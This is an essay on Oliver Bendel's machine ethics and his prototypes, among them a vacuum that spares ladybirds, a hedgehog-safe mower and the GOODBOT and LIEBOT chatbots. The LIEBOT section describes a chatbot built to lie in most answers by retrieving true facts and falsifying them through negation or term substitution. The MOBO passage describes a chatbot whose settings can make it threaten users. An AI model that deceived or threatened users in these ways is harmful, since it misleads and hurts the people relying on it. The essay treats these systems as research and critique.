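# Oliver Bendel's Machine Ethics and His Experimental Moral Chatbots

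## Who is Oliver Bendel, and what does he mean by a moral machine?

Oliver Bendel is a German philosopher of technology and a professor at the School of Business of FHNW, a university of applied sciences in northwestern Switzerland. In machine ethics, his main field, researchers study whether machines can follow moral rules and try to build some that do. Since 2012 he and his students have made a series of small experimental systems, including a chatbot that reacts to users in distress, another that lies to its users, and a robot vacuum cleaner that stops for ladybirds.

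Bendel was born in Ulm in 1968. He studied philosophy, German philology and information science at Konstanz, then took a doctorate in information systems at St. Gallen. According to *Scientist*, the biography on his website, his dissertation dealt with humanlike software agents and early forms of social robots. Some of these were teaching programs, on-screen figures that guide a learner through a subject. In *Über gute und böse Maschinen* ("On good and evil machines"), a 2013 article for the trade magazine ict, Bendel asked what would happen if such a program told its pupils the opposite of the truth. One of his chatbots did roughly this three years later.

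He also headed technical and research groups in Germany and Switzerland, including an e-learning centre at the University of St. Gallen. FHNW made him a professor in April 2009, and in 2010 he took over a course on computing, ethics and society, as he recounts in *AI Ethics at the FHNW*. By his own count, he has more than 600 publications. About 250 of them are encyclopedia articles, which may explain why so much of his work consists of coining and classifying terms.

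### Machine ethics and its neighbours

Machine ethics was already a field when Bendel began publishing articles on it in 2012. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had published *Moral Machines* in 2009, and Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson had published the collection *Machine Ethics* in 2011. Bendel set out his own view of the discipline most fully in an essay for *APuZ 6–8/2018 kurz gefasst* (2018), a magazine issue on artificial intelligence from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb).

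Philosophers commonly separate moral agents, who can act rightly or wrongly, from moral patients, who can be wronged. Bendel prefers to call them subjects and objects of morality, and he does not count robots among the objects. In his view, we may hit or smash a robot, and if this upsets somebody, we have wronged that person, not the robot. The same applies to teddy bears and sacred stones. He says he would change his mind if machines one day felt something, could suffer or had a kind of will to live, but he sees no sign of this.

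Bendel considers some machines new and rather strange *subjects* of morality. They can take in several options very fast and choose among them by following a moral rule they were given or by estimating the consequences. Machine ethics is the discipline of studying and making these subjects. Bendel uses "ethics" for the discipline and "morality" for what it studies, a distinction that English speakers often drop.

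Information ethics, by contrast, concerns the moral questions that arise when people use information and communication technology. In *KI und Robotik*, a set of lecture slides, Bendel (2018) lists questions from both fields about a Chinese robot vacuum with a built-in surveillance camera. The questions for information ethics and the other applied fields are what to make of the small animals that the vacuum sucks in and kills, and what happens to the data it collects about people and their homes. The questions for machine ethics are whether the vacuum should spare small animals, whether it should have a menu for setting its morality (one that might permit it to kill spiders), and whether it should be able to leave the residents out of its surveillance. Both lists include the animals, but the applied fields deal with the actions of a person who owns or sells a vacuum, while machine ethics deals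 with the actions of the vacuum itself.

Robot ethics is harder to define. In the ict article, Bendel called it both the germ cell of machine ethics and a special field within it. He wrote that it became a serious discipline in the 1990s, when robots were the most conspicuous autonomous systems, and that machine ethics then widened the scope to software agents, drones, trading programs and cars. Other writers use the term for the moral status of robots or for their effects on people. The final report *Soziale Roboter, Empathie und Emotionen* ("Social robots, empathy and emotions") states that definitions of robot ethics differ widely and cites Bendel among its examples.

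### "Machine morality" on the model of "artificial intelligence"

A moral machine is a partly or fully autonomous system that people have built to follow moral rules. In *Machine morality reflects certain aspects of human morality*, an interview with the film-education site kinofenster.de, Bendel called the debate about whether machines are truly intelligent or truly moral "utterly superfluous". He uses "machine morality" the way computer scientists use "artificial intelligence", as a technical term that began as a metaphor. The discipline of AI produces artificial intelligence, which simulates some aspects of human intelligence, and hardly anyone takes the name to mean that a Go program has a human mind. Machine ethics likewise produces machine morality, which simulates some aspects of human morality.

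He doesn't accept every metaphor, though. In the handbook chapter *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* (2019) ("Why do we need machine ethics?"), he distinguishes metaphors that make a thing intelligible from ones that falsify it, and counts "the brain is a computer" among the latter. He also borrows the distinction between weak and strong from AI. Weak machine ethics simulates human morality, while strong machine ethics aims to achieve it. Bendel adds that one could also aim for a machine morality free of human weaknesses, or one altogether unlike ours, though he isn't sure the word "morality" would still apply to the second.

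The comparison with AI has a weakness. We can call a Go program intelligent because of its results, whether or not anything in it understands Go. But many people, including Bendel, think that the will behind an act is part of what makes it good. Following the philosopher Annemarie Pieper, he ties good and evil to a good or evil will. Machines have no will, so a moral machine can behave acceptably without being good. Bendel is willing to consider saying that a machine entrusted with a task has a kind of primary responsibility, but he doesn't think we can hold it to account, writing in the bpb essay that we can't pull it by the ears and that if it has ears it won't mind.

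Bendel says that most moral machines resemble human fundamentalists because they cling stubbornly to the rules that people have drilled into them. *Terms and Concepts Introduced by Oliver Bendel*, a 2026 list on his website, calls this "proxy morality", meaning that the machine carries out moral rules defined by humans and has no consciousness or responsibility of its own.

Some critics object even to saying that a machine "decides". Bendel replies that anyone so strict will find it hard to talk about machines at all, since in a certain sense robots don't play football either.

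### Simple and complex moral machines

In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, a 2016 conference paper, Bendel separated simple moral machines from complex ones. He did so because public debate about moral machines tends to start with the self-driving car that must choose whom to run over. He thinks this is a poor place to begin, since people usually fail at such choices too.

A simple moral machine follows "a few simple rules in the standard situations" its designers developed it for. It may also reach correct decisions by observing and by analysing stored cases. One of Bendel's examples is a wind turbine with ultrasonic sensors and image recognition, which could shut down when birds or bats approach, since they often die in the rotors. A complex moral machine must master many morally charged situations, as a self-driving car would in accidents involving people.

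Bendel offers the two terms as a rough guide and deliberately draws no sharp border between them. One reason is that a complex machine can become a simple one if its designers narrow the task far enough. For example, a car that brakes for every human and decides only how hard to brake for animals does not have to rank human lives. A machine can also be a moral machine only some of the time. FHNW's *The GOODBOT Project* (2016) quotes Bendel describing his first chatbot as an ordinary one until a conversation turns extreme.

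Wallach and Allen had made a related distinction in *Moral Machines* between operational and functional morality. A machine has operational morality when its designers have foreseen the situations it will meet and settled the right response beforehand, so the moral thinking stays with the people who make and use it. It has functional morality once it can assess a moral situation and respond to it itself. Most of Bendel's simple moral machines would count as operational, but he sorts machines by how many difficult situations they have to handle, while Wallach and Allen sort them by how much of the moral assessment takes place inside them. Some of his simple machines decide from stored cases, which already leans towards functional morality.

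### Why he also builds immoral machines

Bendel has deliberately built machines that break moral rules. He calls one type, which tells untruths in natural language, the Munchausen machine, after the lying baron. He justifies this work by arguing that ethics is a science, the study of good and evil, and is itself neither, so it need not produce the good. In *The moral of the machine*, an interview for the German media-education site Teachtoday, he likewise said that ethicists need not be good people, just as physicians need not be healthy.

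Bendel also wants to see what machine morality looks like when it produces behaviour that has no human model. For example, a lying chatbot with access to search engines can look up the truth first and then twist it by methods no human liar would use.

Bendel reports in *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* that a woman in the audience at a panel discussion in Hamburg in November 2017 objected to this work. She told him that he, as a German, must not bring forth evil in order to study it, and that he was a Nazi if he did. He replies that one has to look at what the evil consists of. He considers any project that harms people or animals incompatible with his own morality, rejects animal experiments altogether, and regards the limits on such work as a matter for the ethics of science.

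His other safeguard is to keep the immoral machines in the laboratory. He thinks machine ethics should face as few prohibitions as physics, and in the bpb essay he even considers building "the atomic bomb of machine ethics" and leaving it there, but admits that this might be too risky because one could hardly keep it locked up. This practical concern seems right to me, and it also applies to milder cases, because Bendel presents his prototypes at conferences and in the press, where others can learn the method even if the program stays in the laboratory.

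### From trade magazine to prototype

Bendel usually sketches an idea in a trade magazine, offers it as a student project, supervises the work for some months and then presents the result at a conference. He wrote about simple moral machines in December 2013 on the Swiss IT news site inside-it.ch, under a title that means "I brake for animals too", and developed the idea in conference papers in 2015 and 2016. He first described the animal-friendly vacuum cleaner in the magazine Netzwoche in 2014 and presented it as LADYBIRD in 2017.

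Bendel usually presents his work at the AAAI Spring Symposia, small meetings run by the main American scientific society for AI. He had papers there in 2016, 2017 and 2018, and his page in FHNW's publication database, *Bendel, Oliver*, lists a 2023 AAAI paper on robots that work in bars.

The students do much of the inventing. In 2013 Bendel described two term papers. One student worked out a formula for a self-driving car to apply in an accident, and another talked to commercial chatbots about suicide and killing. *Towards Moral Prompt Engineering*, on Bendel's website, gives later examples. Simon Giller wrote a bachelor thesis on a markup language for moral rules. Bendel initiated the thesis and Elzbieta Pustulka supervised it. In 2024 Myriam Rellstab wrote instructions to make GPT-4o, a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce language), safe for classroom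 use. She presented interim results in May and expected to finish in August.

Bendel regards building moral machines as a form of research. *Oliver Bendel Joins the University of Potsdam as Visiting Scholar*, which announces his stay from September 2026 to August 2027, calls his method "constructive-experimental". He starts from a moral rule and builds a prototype to find out whether the rule can be implemented technically. He then examines the prototype for contradictions and unexpected consequences, and uses what he learns to reconsider the ethics.

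The latest total of Bendel's artifacts and concepts is 25, given in *25 Artifacts and Concepts of ME and SR*, which dates from around the start of 2024. That total includes concepts as well as finished artifacts, and covers social robotics as well as machine ethics, so fewer than 25 are working moral machines. An older post on the same site lists 13 inventions in machine ethics since 2012, nine of which he and his teams had built.

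### The books and the public role

*Die Moral in der Maschine* ("The morality in the machine"; Heise Medien, 2016) collects Bendel's contributions to machine ethics. He also edited a larger work, the *Handbuch Maschinenethik*, which Springer published in October 2019 after three years of work. It has 23 chapters, some in German and some in English, and 469 pages. According to the publisher's blurb, as reproduced by the bookseller Alibris, it covers foundations, fields of application and prototypes, as well as robot ethics and law.

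In *About the "Handbuch Maschinenethik"*, Bendel names the main contributors to the handbook he edited. They include the philosophers Julian Nida-Rümelin, Catrin Misselhorn and Janina Loh, the legal scholars Eric Hilgendorf and Monika Simmler, and the computer scientists Matthias Scheutz and Luís Moniz Pereira. Bendel's early prototypes mostly worked with rules written by hand, but not all the contributors share this approach. Scheutz and the psychologist Bertram Malle argue in their chapter that nobody can program the vast network of human norms in advance, so robots will have to learn them.

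German readers already had an introduction to machine ethics in Misselhorn's *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* ("Basic questions of machine ethics"), which Reclam had published the year before, in 2018. The handbook was broader and brought together philosophers, lawyers and engineers. In *A Handbook on Machine Ethics*, Bendel presented it as a counterpart to the American research that dominates the discipline. He reported 53,000 downloads after a little over a year, a good number for such a specialised book, although downloads are a poor measure of its influence on other people's research.

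Bendel also discusses his field outside the university. He answered written questions on robotics and AI for a committee of the German parliament in June 2016, gives newspaper interviews, and appeared in a 2022 ARTE television programme about whether people will come to love robots. According to his preface to *300 Keywords Soziale Robotik*, he has run the websites informationsethik.net since 2012 and maschinenethik.net since 2013. In August 2019 he added robophilosophy.com, where he announces new projects. Much of the public information about those projects comes from that site.

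## How does an annotated decision tree make a machine act morally?

A decision tree is a chart of questions that lead step by step to an action. Economists and programmers have long used such charts, but hardly anyone else in machine ethics did when Bendel began drawing them for moral machines in 2015. Bendel added annotations, which are notes next to the questions where the designers explain why they are asking them. The designers have to include moral reasons. The notes are for people, while the machine only works through the questions, following the "yes" or "no" branch each time, and carries out the action it reaches.

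### From a task to a tree

Bendel set out the procedure in his 2016 conference paper on simple moral machines. The designers first choose a system and check whether it could be a moral machine. A robot in a volcano crater or on Mars rarely faces a moral conflict, while a vehicle in city traffic often does. Then they narrow the focus to a single task, because each tree covers only one.

Next they set the goals by deciding whether the machine should save lives or avoid injuries, and whether it should protect people or animals. Then they list the actions open to the machine, before writing any questions. One of Bendel's examples is a drone that photographs plants and animals but not people. It can take no picture, take one from a great height, or take pictures from various heights.

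The designers write the root question only at this point, and all the other questions branch from it. For a robot vacuum it might be "Is there anything on my track?" If the answer is no, the vacuum carries on as usual. If the answer is yes, the next question is whether the thing is an animal, and then how big it is and what kind.

The designers write the annotations as they build the tree. An assumption leads them to a question, which requires another assumption, and they continue until the whole tree looks right. They can add economic and safety reasons to the moral ones and number each kind separately. At the question about plants in the drone's tree, for example, a designer might note that drones hardly affect plants, so the drone may fly close. Bendel adds that newer research has found signs of communication in plants, so the note may be wrong. Without the note, a colleague would see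 only that the drone flies close to plants, and would have no stated assumption to dispute.

Finally, the designers add the remaining questions and test the result. Bendel thinks 10 to 20 questions are manageable and still fit on a screen. The designers look for dead ends and for loops that would keep the machine from ever reaching an action. They also check that the machine can answer each question clearly with its sensors, which has been the hardest condition to meet in practice.

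Designers cannot use this procedure to determine which moral assumptions are correct. Bendel says the assumptions in his examples need not be cogent or widely shared, and he requires only that people write down their reasons.

### The car that brakes for animals

The main worked example in the 2016 paper is a car, either self-driving or with driver assistance, that brakes for every human. The interesting branches of its decision tree concern animals.

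While driving, the car checks its lane for objects less than 40 metres away. If it detects a person, it makes an emergency stop. It should avoid hitting bigger animals and give special consideration to rare ones, but it does not brake for insects or molluscs. It also brakes for large inanimate objects, which could damage the car and endanger the passengers. Bendel leaves out small but dangerous objects such as nails to keep the tree manageable.

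Bendel notes that a formula should replace the fixed 40 metres, since the distance may be too short at high speeds and too long at low ones. A rough calculation, which is not Bendel's, illustrates this. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. Its stopping distance is *vt + v²/2a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. At 50 km/h the car covers about 7 metres while reacting and 14 while braking, or 21 in all. At 120 km/h it covers about 17 and 79, or 96 in all. With these assumptions, 40 metres is the right distance only at about 74 km/h. A car travelling at 120 km/h that began to react 40 metres from an animal would still be doing about 100 km/h when it hit it. At 50 km/h the car would brake hard and stop 19 metres short, perhaps for a deer that was about to leave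 the road.

Bendel's reason for exempting insects is economic. A car that braked for them would brake constantly, and in the warmer seasons it might not move at all. This is hard to dispute as a rule for driving, but it puts an economic reason above a moral one, and the method gives designers no criterion for when that is acceptable. Bendel suggests that they could rank their assumptions, with the moral ones above the economic ones or the other way round. For the car, he fixed the priorities in advance.

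Nobody has built this car, and Bendel (2022) calls it purely conceptual in *Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines for the Protection and Preservation*, a review of machines that encounter animals. He presented the idea to Daimler and Audi and got the impression that carmakers regard dead small animals as collateral damage. The law is another obstacle, since some countries may prohibit drivers from braking for small animals. Bendel now thinks the system should switch on only when there is hardly any traffic. He also suggests that a car could pass over an animal between its wheels, perhaps by raising its body. A Mercedes S-Class can raise its body by 8 centimetres before a side impact.

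### LADYBIRD as proposed and as built

The robot vacuum got further, as Bendel (2017) presented its decision tree in *LADYBIRD* and announced that students would build a prototype. The tree starts with vacuuming, then checks whether something is in the way, whether it is an animal, and how big it is. A cat is too big to fit into the suction opening, so it is in no danger, but a ladybird can fit, so the vacuum stops at once.

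Bendel proposed three ways for the robot vacuum to recognise a ladybird. A colour sensor would detect red or yellowish objects. Pattern recognition would measure the size and spacing of the dots on the wings. Image recognition would identify the whole animal or its species. He wanted to combine them because a piece of pizza can also be red with dots, and the robot should normally remove it. He also considered having the robot collect ladybirds in a separate container so that the owner could release them outdoors. The robot would then not have to stop, but it might injure the insects.

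Three business computing students built the prototype later in 2017. It had only the colour sensor because, according to Bendel, the students had too little time and too little experience with the other techniques. He calls the result a primitive robot that could at least illustrate the idea. It recognises an "abstracted ladybug", stops in front of it and gives a warning sound, for which the students chose a woman's cry "for reasons unknown".

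Bendel reports that the team used the annotated tree, but the prototype's colour sensor could not determine whether something was an animal or how big it was. It could only detect whether something of the right colour was in front of it, so the prototype would presumably have spared other objects of that colour, such as pizza. The prototype shows that a designer can attach a moral rule to a vacuum cleaner, which few people would have doubted, but not that the vacuum can apply the rule to insects on a real floor.

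Some of the publicity claimed more for the projects. *Toward animal-friendly robots* (2018), a press text from the academic publisher De Gruyter, says that the vacuum waits until the insect has moved on, and it lists the self-driving car among the "prototypes".

### Hedgehogs, bears and a new discipline

Bendel concedes that ladybirds on the living-room floor are not a pressing problem. Hedgehogs are a more serious matter, because robotic lawnmowers kill young ones in the dark. He guesses that thousands die this way worldwide each year. Between June 2019 and January 2020, four students built HAPPY HEDGEHOG, a mower that detects hedgehogs. When its thermal camera picks up a warm object in its path, the mower pauses and points the camera at the object. An image-recognition program, which the students trained on more than 300 hedgehog pictures, then checks whether it is a hedgehog. If it is,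 the mower stops for longer. A lamp on top helps at night, according to Robophilosophy's *More and More Animal-Friendly Machines* (2026), a page on Bendel's website.

Bendel reports that the machine detected hedgehogs "with ease" in the laboratory. He gives no error rate alongside this claim, and he expects tall grass, dirty lenses and hedgehogs facing the other way to make detection harder outdoors. For a mower, missing a hedgehog is much worse than a false alarm, so a useful test would count the two errors separately.

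The students did not use an annotated decision tree. They hardly needed one, because the moral rule was simply to stop for hedgehogs. Nearly all the work went into recognising the animal. This suggests that the trees are most useful when a machine must treat several kinds of things differently, as the car and the drone must, and add little when it only has to spare one kind of thing.

ANIFACE was a plan for recognising individual animals by their faces. The original proposal of July 2021, reproduced in Robophilosophy's *Defining Tomorrow* (2022), covered bears and wolves and considered reading the animals' emotions. Ali Yürekkirmaz, the student who took on the project, chose bears. In his design, cameras in the Alps identify a bear without the need for a collar or implanted chip. The system then looks up whether that bear counts as harmless or dangerous and alerts the authorities or people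 nearby. He also interviewed a wildlife-monitoring expert and surveyed part of the public. A later conference paper by Bendel and Yürekkirmaz, whose abstract appears in Robophilosophy's *ACI 2022 Proccedings*, recommends starting with fixed cameras and adding drones and ground robots later, all connected to a control centre.

There are no test results for ANIFACE because there was no system to test. Robophilosophy's *ANIFACE* reports that the algorithm still had to be developed when Yürekkirmaz handed in his thesis in January 2022. Other researchers, unconnected to Bendel, have shown that software can recognize individual bears. University of Victoria's *Facial recognition AI software identifies individual bears* describes BearID, a program that identified individual grizzlies correctly 84% of the time after training on thousands of pictures from two sites. Carron (2026), in *AI enables a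 who's who of brown bears in Alaska*, reports on PoseSwin, a newer program from the Swiss institute EPFL. An accuracy of 84% may be good enough for counting bears, but with about one wrong identification in six, a system like ANIFACE could send people after a harmless bear or fail to warn them of a dangerous one.

Bendel places all these projects in animal-machine interaction, the study and design of encounters between animals and machines. The field builds on animal-computer interaction, which Clara Mancini pioneered. He sorts the machines by how much they do. Passive machines observe animals, active ones spare them (as LADYBIRD and HAPPY HEDGEHOG do), and proactive ones would help them, for instance by carrying a fawn out of a field before the harvest. Proactive machines are mostly a vision so far. In April 2026 he published a short book on animal-machine interaction, and in August he argued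 at a conference in Dublin that it should be its own discipline. Robophilosophy's *Tech for Tails* (2026) names him as host of the field's main conference, scheduled for 2 to 5 December 2026 at FHNW.

Bendel's own survey of animal-friendly machines suggests that engineers can build them without machine ethics. DTBird, a system for wind turbines, detects birds and stops the rotors, though often not fast enough. The German company Angsa makes a lawn-cleaning robot that tells cigarette butts from insects, and Bendel acknowledges that Angsa did not explicitly draw on machine ethics. The discipline could still offer engineers a written record of why a machine spares one animal and not another.

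### The morality menu

People disagree about which animals a vacuum should spare, and some vacuum specifically to remove spiders. In 2018 Bendel proposed the morality menu, a display with sliders that switch individual moral rules on or off, so that users can transfer their own morality to the machine. He sketched one for LADYBIRD and another for a voice assistant that makes bookings by phone, like Google Duplex.

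The first working version was for a chatbot called MOBO, which three students built between June 2019 and January 2020. According to Robophilosophy's *The CARE-MOMO Project* (2022), the user enters some personal details and then sets nine rules of conduct. The settings determine whether MOBO compliments the user, shows prejudice in its answers, or makes threats. It addresses users by name, formally or informally.

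In *The morality menu project* (2020), Bendel concluded that a menu could be a valuable extension for certain moral machines. Simon Giller then built the idea into his markup language, a standard format for writing down moral rules and passing them to a machine. In 2022 Bendel and Marc Heimann designed a menu that lets people in care choose how Lio, a care robot from F&P Robotics, treats them.

### Is the owner's morality enough?

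The menu rests on Bendel's argument in the LADYBIRD paper that in many situations in the house and garden, only the individual morality of residents and owners counts. The vacuum does what its owner would have done, which is why the owner bought it. Anyone with other views can buy another device, just as some shoppers buy organic or fair-trade products and others don't. Bendel was replying to critics, who often say that moral machines would need a global ethics and that the project must fail because there isn't one.

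This is a good answer to the critics he has in mind. A company can sell a ladybird-friendly vacuum to people who like ladybirds without first persuading everyone else to care about them. But it doesn't follow that *only* the owner's morality counts, because the ladybirds are the ones harmed. The comparison with fair trade has the same gap, since shoppers' freedom to buy ordinary coffee doesn't settle whether the growers are owed more.

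This difficulty doesn't arise with MOBO and the care robot, because the person who moves the sliders is also the person the machine compliments or threatens. With LADYBIRD, the rules affect a different party from the one that sets them.

Some of Bendel's own views count against a broad reading of his argument. In 2021 he supported a Swiss initiative for the basic rights of primates, and he wanted to extend the rights to life and physical integrity to "other mammals as well as reptiles and amphibians", as Robophilosophy quotes him. He said the aim was to protect animals from humans. If hedgehogs, as mammals, have a right to life, an owner who switches off the hedgehog rule to get the lawn finished is violating it, even if the owner's own morality permits this. The car tree is also hard to reconcile with these rights, because it sorts animals by size and rarity, and a common mouse has as much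 right to life as a rare deer.

Bendel's list does not include insects, so he could consistently lock the rule for hedgehogs and let the owner decide about ladybirds and spiders. Whether that is the right line depends on what insects can feel. *Soziale Roboter aus ethischer Sicht* ("Social robots from an ethical point of view"), a report chapter that cites Bendel, ties moral rights to sentience, consciousness or the capacity to suffer. By that standard, the owner's preferences do not affect whether a ladybird has rights.

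### Objections and reception

Bendel himself raises several objections to decision trees. One is that philosophy gets too little attention, because the trees don't draw on established ethical theories, such as those based on duties or consequences, and the designers may have only a layman's understanding of morality. He answers that the trees' ease of use is a benefit, because it takes away people's fear of moral machines, and that an additional document can supply the theory. He admits elsewhere in the paper that such a document makes the model harder to take in as a whole.

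Another objection is that morality is more than measuring things and working through a list, and at its best includes instinct and empathy. Many people would rather run over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten, but a car that decides only by size, species and rarity has no such feeling. Bendel thinks developers should respect these feelings, but he also sees a chance for a more rational debate. Ugly animals may be rare or important to their ecosystem, so the car's lack of empathy may even be an advantage here.

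Bendel says less about the technical objections. He asks what happens if measurements are uncertain, if somebody tricks the camera, or if the module that operates the robot conflicts with the moral module. He leaves these questions open, but calls for better sensors and an overall architecture that prevents such conflicts. Uncertain measurements are an especially serious problem for his method because the tree accepts only yes or no. If the camera image indicates a 60% chance that a shape is a hedgehog, somebody has to make the moral choice of how high the probability must be before the machine stops. Bendel mentions Bayesian networks, which calculate with probabilities, as an alternative for future research.

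There are few independent assessments. As Bendel proudly notes, Misselhorn opens her introduction to machine ethics with the LADYBIRD example, which suggests that it is useful for teaching. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, cites him in passing while discussing top-down approaches, in which people give the machine its moral rules instead of letting it learn them. She doubts that such approaches can work in practice if they depend on a particular ethical theory, since ethical theory is ambiguous. This doubt largely doesn't apply to Bendel's trees because they don't depend on a particular theory, but that also leaves them without philosophical grounding, as he concedes.

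The most thorough survey is *Implementations in Machine Ethics* by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020). They classified 49 papers describing 48 machines. None of the papers is Bendel's, and they cite his handbook only as an example of theoretical writing. They don't explain why they left out his prototypes, but the reason need not be quality, since their criteria excluded theses, general proposals without implementation details, and programs that behave unethically on purpose.

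By the definitions in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey, Bendel's trees would be top-down, rule-based systems. The survey lists "decision tree" under machine learning, where it means a tree that a computer derives from examples, while Bendel's designers write theirs by hand. Most of the machines in the survey are also top-down, but almost three quarters are not built for any specific domain, so Bendel's focus on vacuums and mowers is unusual. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that every exception makes a strict rule longer, which is a good reason for his limit of 20 questions. Moral machines are hard to evaluate when people disagree about what is right, but Tolmeijer and colleagues think this matters less in practice if designers keep the machines to mundane situations. That lends some support to Bendel's preference for simple machines.

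## How did the good, lying and emotion-reading chatbots work?

In 2012 a student working for Bendel typed sentences such as "I want to kill myself" into various chatbots. Most answered badly, according to Robophilosophy's *A Look Back at GOODBOT*. Bendel writes in his chapter of *Talk with the Bots* (2018) that some replied that the subject didn't interest them, and others went back to the topic they were programmed for. He imagined a young person with psychological problems reading such answers, and set out to design a better chatbot.

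### GOODBOT's seven rules

He started with rules for the designers. Bendel (2013) published seven of these meta rules in a Swiss business magazine before the project began. In paraphrase, they are:

1. GOODBOT makes it clear that it is a machine.
2. It takes the user's problems seriously and helps where it can.
3. It does not hurt the user by its looks, gestures or words.
4. It does not lie, or else makes clear that it is lying.
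5. It does not moralise, and it is allowed to be fun.
6. It does not spy on the user or evaluate the conversations.
7. After some time it nudges the user back to real life.

The first and last rules are meant to stop people from losing themselves in an illusory world, and the fourth is meant to create trust. Bendel saw at once that the rules could clash. For example, rule 7 could make the chatbot send a user away in the middle of a conversation about a real problem, so he gave rule 2 precedence in such cases.

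The three students who built GOODBOT changed two of the rules. In their version of rule 4, GOODBOT generally doesn't lie unless the truth would hurt the user and so break rule 3. In *Das LIEBOT-Projekt* (2020), Bendel gives the example that GOODBOT should never say yes to a user who asks whether he is ugly. The students' version permits lies that the user never finds out about, whereas Bendel's permitted only lies that the chatbot admits to.

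The students had to change Rule 6 because a chatbot that may not evaluate conversations can't notice that somebody is in trouble. They allowed GOODBOT to evaluate conversations only to improve its own statements and questions. This is a modest exception for a program on a single computer, but a company that stores millions of chats could claim the same purpose.

### From small talk to an emergency number

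The students, Christian Horn, Mario Moser and Justin Toubia, used a free chatbot program called Verbot and presented their prototype in early 2014. GOODBOT first asks for the user's name, age, gender and place of residence, then about their situation and interests. According to FHNW, age and work situation can be enough for it to classify a user as critical. It then mostly lets the user talk, and scores whatever they type.

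Most input is neutral, and GOODBOT answers it from Verbot's standard knowledge base. The students added a second knowledge base of alarming words and sentences, such as "suicide" and "I have lost my job", which earn points. As the points add up, GOODBOT escalates. On the first two levels it asks further questions and tries to calm the user or cheer them up. On the third it gives out an emergency number and asks the user to call it. Because such numbers usually work in only one country, GOODBOT estimates the user's location from their IP address. Bendel points out that he and the students, not the machine, decided that an emergency justifies this intrusion.

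Suppose GOODBOT escalates at 3, 6 and 9 points (these scores are invented). A user talks about the weather (0 points) and then about a lost job (3 points), and GOODBOT asks what happened. The user writes that everything is pointless (4 more points), and GOODBOT tries to console them. A statement of suicidal intent (5 more points) brings the total to 12, and the user gets the emergency number. But if the user had opened with that statement, the total would be 5 and GOODBOT would only have asked a question. For the user to get the number immediately, the designers would have to give such a statement at least 9 points, so choosing the points is a moral decision even though it looks like a technical one.

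The method also depends on the designers' list of words, so someone who hints at suicide in words the students didn't anticipate earns no points. In *Das GOODBOT-Projekt* (2018), Bendel admits that a dialogue is a fairly complex situation for what he calls a simple moral machine.

Bendel was convinced that such a machine was possible, but he was dissatisfied with the technology. GOODBOT ran locally without an internet connection, so the IP lookup was of little use and hardly anyone could have used the chatbot. There is no known trial with users in distress. Bendel doesn't claim to have found the best solution, and he concedes that GOODBOT's replies might give somebody harmful ideas.

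### LIEBOT, or rule 4 reversed

Bendel reversed rule 4 for his next project, LIEBOT (LÜGENBOT in German), which was meant to lie systematically. Kevin Schwegler, then a student, programmed it in 2016 and connected it to search engines, the chatbot Cleverbot and WordNet, a Princeton database that groups English words by meaning.

When a user asked a question, LIEBOT searched the internet for an answer that was probably true. It then falsified this answer with one of seven strategies, some of which had several variants. The simplest was negation, which people also use. Others replaced a term in the sentence with another, sometimes in several steps and with the help of the connected systems. Bendel and Schwegler adjusted LIEBOT to lie in about 80% of cases. It also had a few ready-made lies about energy drinks and about Basel as a tourist destination.

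Robophilosophy's *Manipulated Chatbots as Munchausen Machines* reports that in the summer of 2016 LIEBOT stated that Donald Trump was President of the United States, using information from Yahoo in a multi-step process. Bendel mentions elsewhere that LIEBOT drew on Yahoo's list of what "people also search for", so it probably started with the true statement that Barack Obama was president, looked up the people whom users also searched for, and replaced his name with one of theirs. LIEBOT's statement about Trump had become true by the end of January 2017, which shows how much the method depends on up-to-date facts.

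LIEBOT's answers could surprise even Bendel. When the newspaper Bild am Sonntag asked who Angela Merkel was, LIEBOT answered that she was the German chancellor and the best rapper in the world, and Bendel couldn't immediately explain why. LIEBOT followed simple rules and did not learn from its conversations, but it drew on so many outside sources that nobody could predict what it would write.

Bendel kept LIEBOT from the general public, but about 50 people who had asked by email were allowed to try it. After a while some of the connected systems disappeared and the interfaces stopped working. The project had no budget, so he could only bury LIEBOT's "corpse" on an Amazon server, as he puts it. He also wrote advice for programmers and users on trustworthy chatbots, which he counts among the project's main benefits.

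### Can a machine lie?

Bendel writes that machines have no consciousness but perhaps do have an intention or a goal. He is content for people to take the word "lie" as a metaphor, as with "machine morality". Robophilosophy adds that Schwegler and Bendel programmed the intent into LIEBOT, so in a way it lies on behalf of its creators.

Claudia Paganini, a philosopher at Innsbruck, discusses whether chatbots can lie in the last chapter of Hug and Pallaver's collection. On a narrow definition, a speaker lies if he asserts something false, believes it to be false, and intends the listener to believe it. Philosophers dispute whether all these conditions are necessary, but most require the intention to deceive, which is the difficult condition for chatbots.

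Paganini suggests that somebody else's intention may be enough for a chatbot to lie. A robot vacuum carries out its owner's intention to have a clean flat, and a chatbot could carry out a person's intention to deceive in the same way. Philosophers have long discussed lies by proxy, such as when a boss forces an employee to say something untrue. Paganini also questions whether an intention always requires consciousness, and concludes that chatbots can lie.

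So far she and Bendel agree. But she doubts that LIEBOT lied, because a lie requires a listener who expects the truth, and LIEBOT's users knew what kind of chatbot it was. They were like a theatre audience, which doesn't accuse the actors of deceit. Paganini infers that LIEBOT wasn't an immoral machine either. A chatbot that adds a few hours of sunshine to the weather forecast for a tourist region would be lying, because people rely on forecasts.

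LIEBOT's own design supports her argument. Its cartoon figure blushed or grew a long nose, depending on the type of lie, and Bendel (2017) explains in *Softwareroboter in der Informationsgesellschaft* that this helped users recognise the lies. The original Rule 4 permits lies that the chatbot makes clear, so LIEBOT arguably obeyed it, even though it was built to break it.

However, a listener who has been warned can still be deceived. A person who knows that a chatbot usually lies may distrust the claim about Merkel's rapping but cannot tell whether it is 19 or 20 degrees in Basel. The same program without the nose and the warning, on an ordinary information site, would meet Paganini's conditions. Whether LIEBOT is an immoral machine then depends on where someone deploys it, which is a good reason for Bendel's caution about releasing it.

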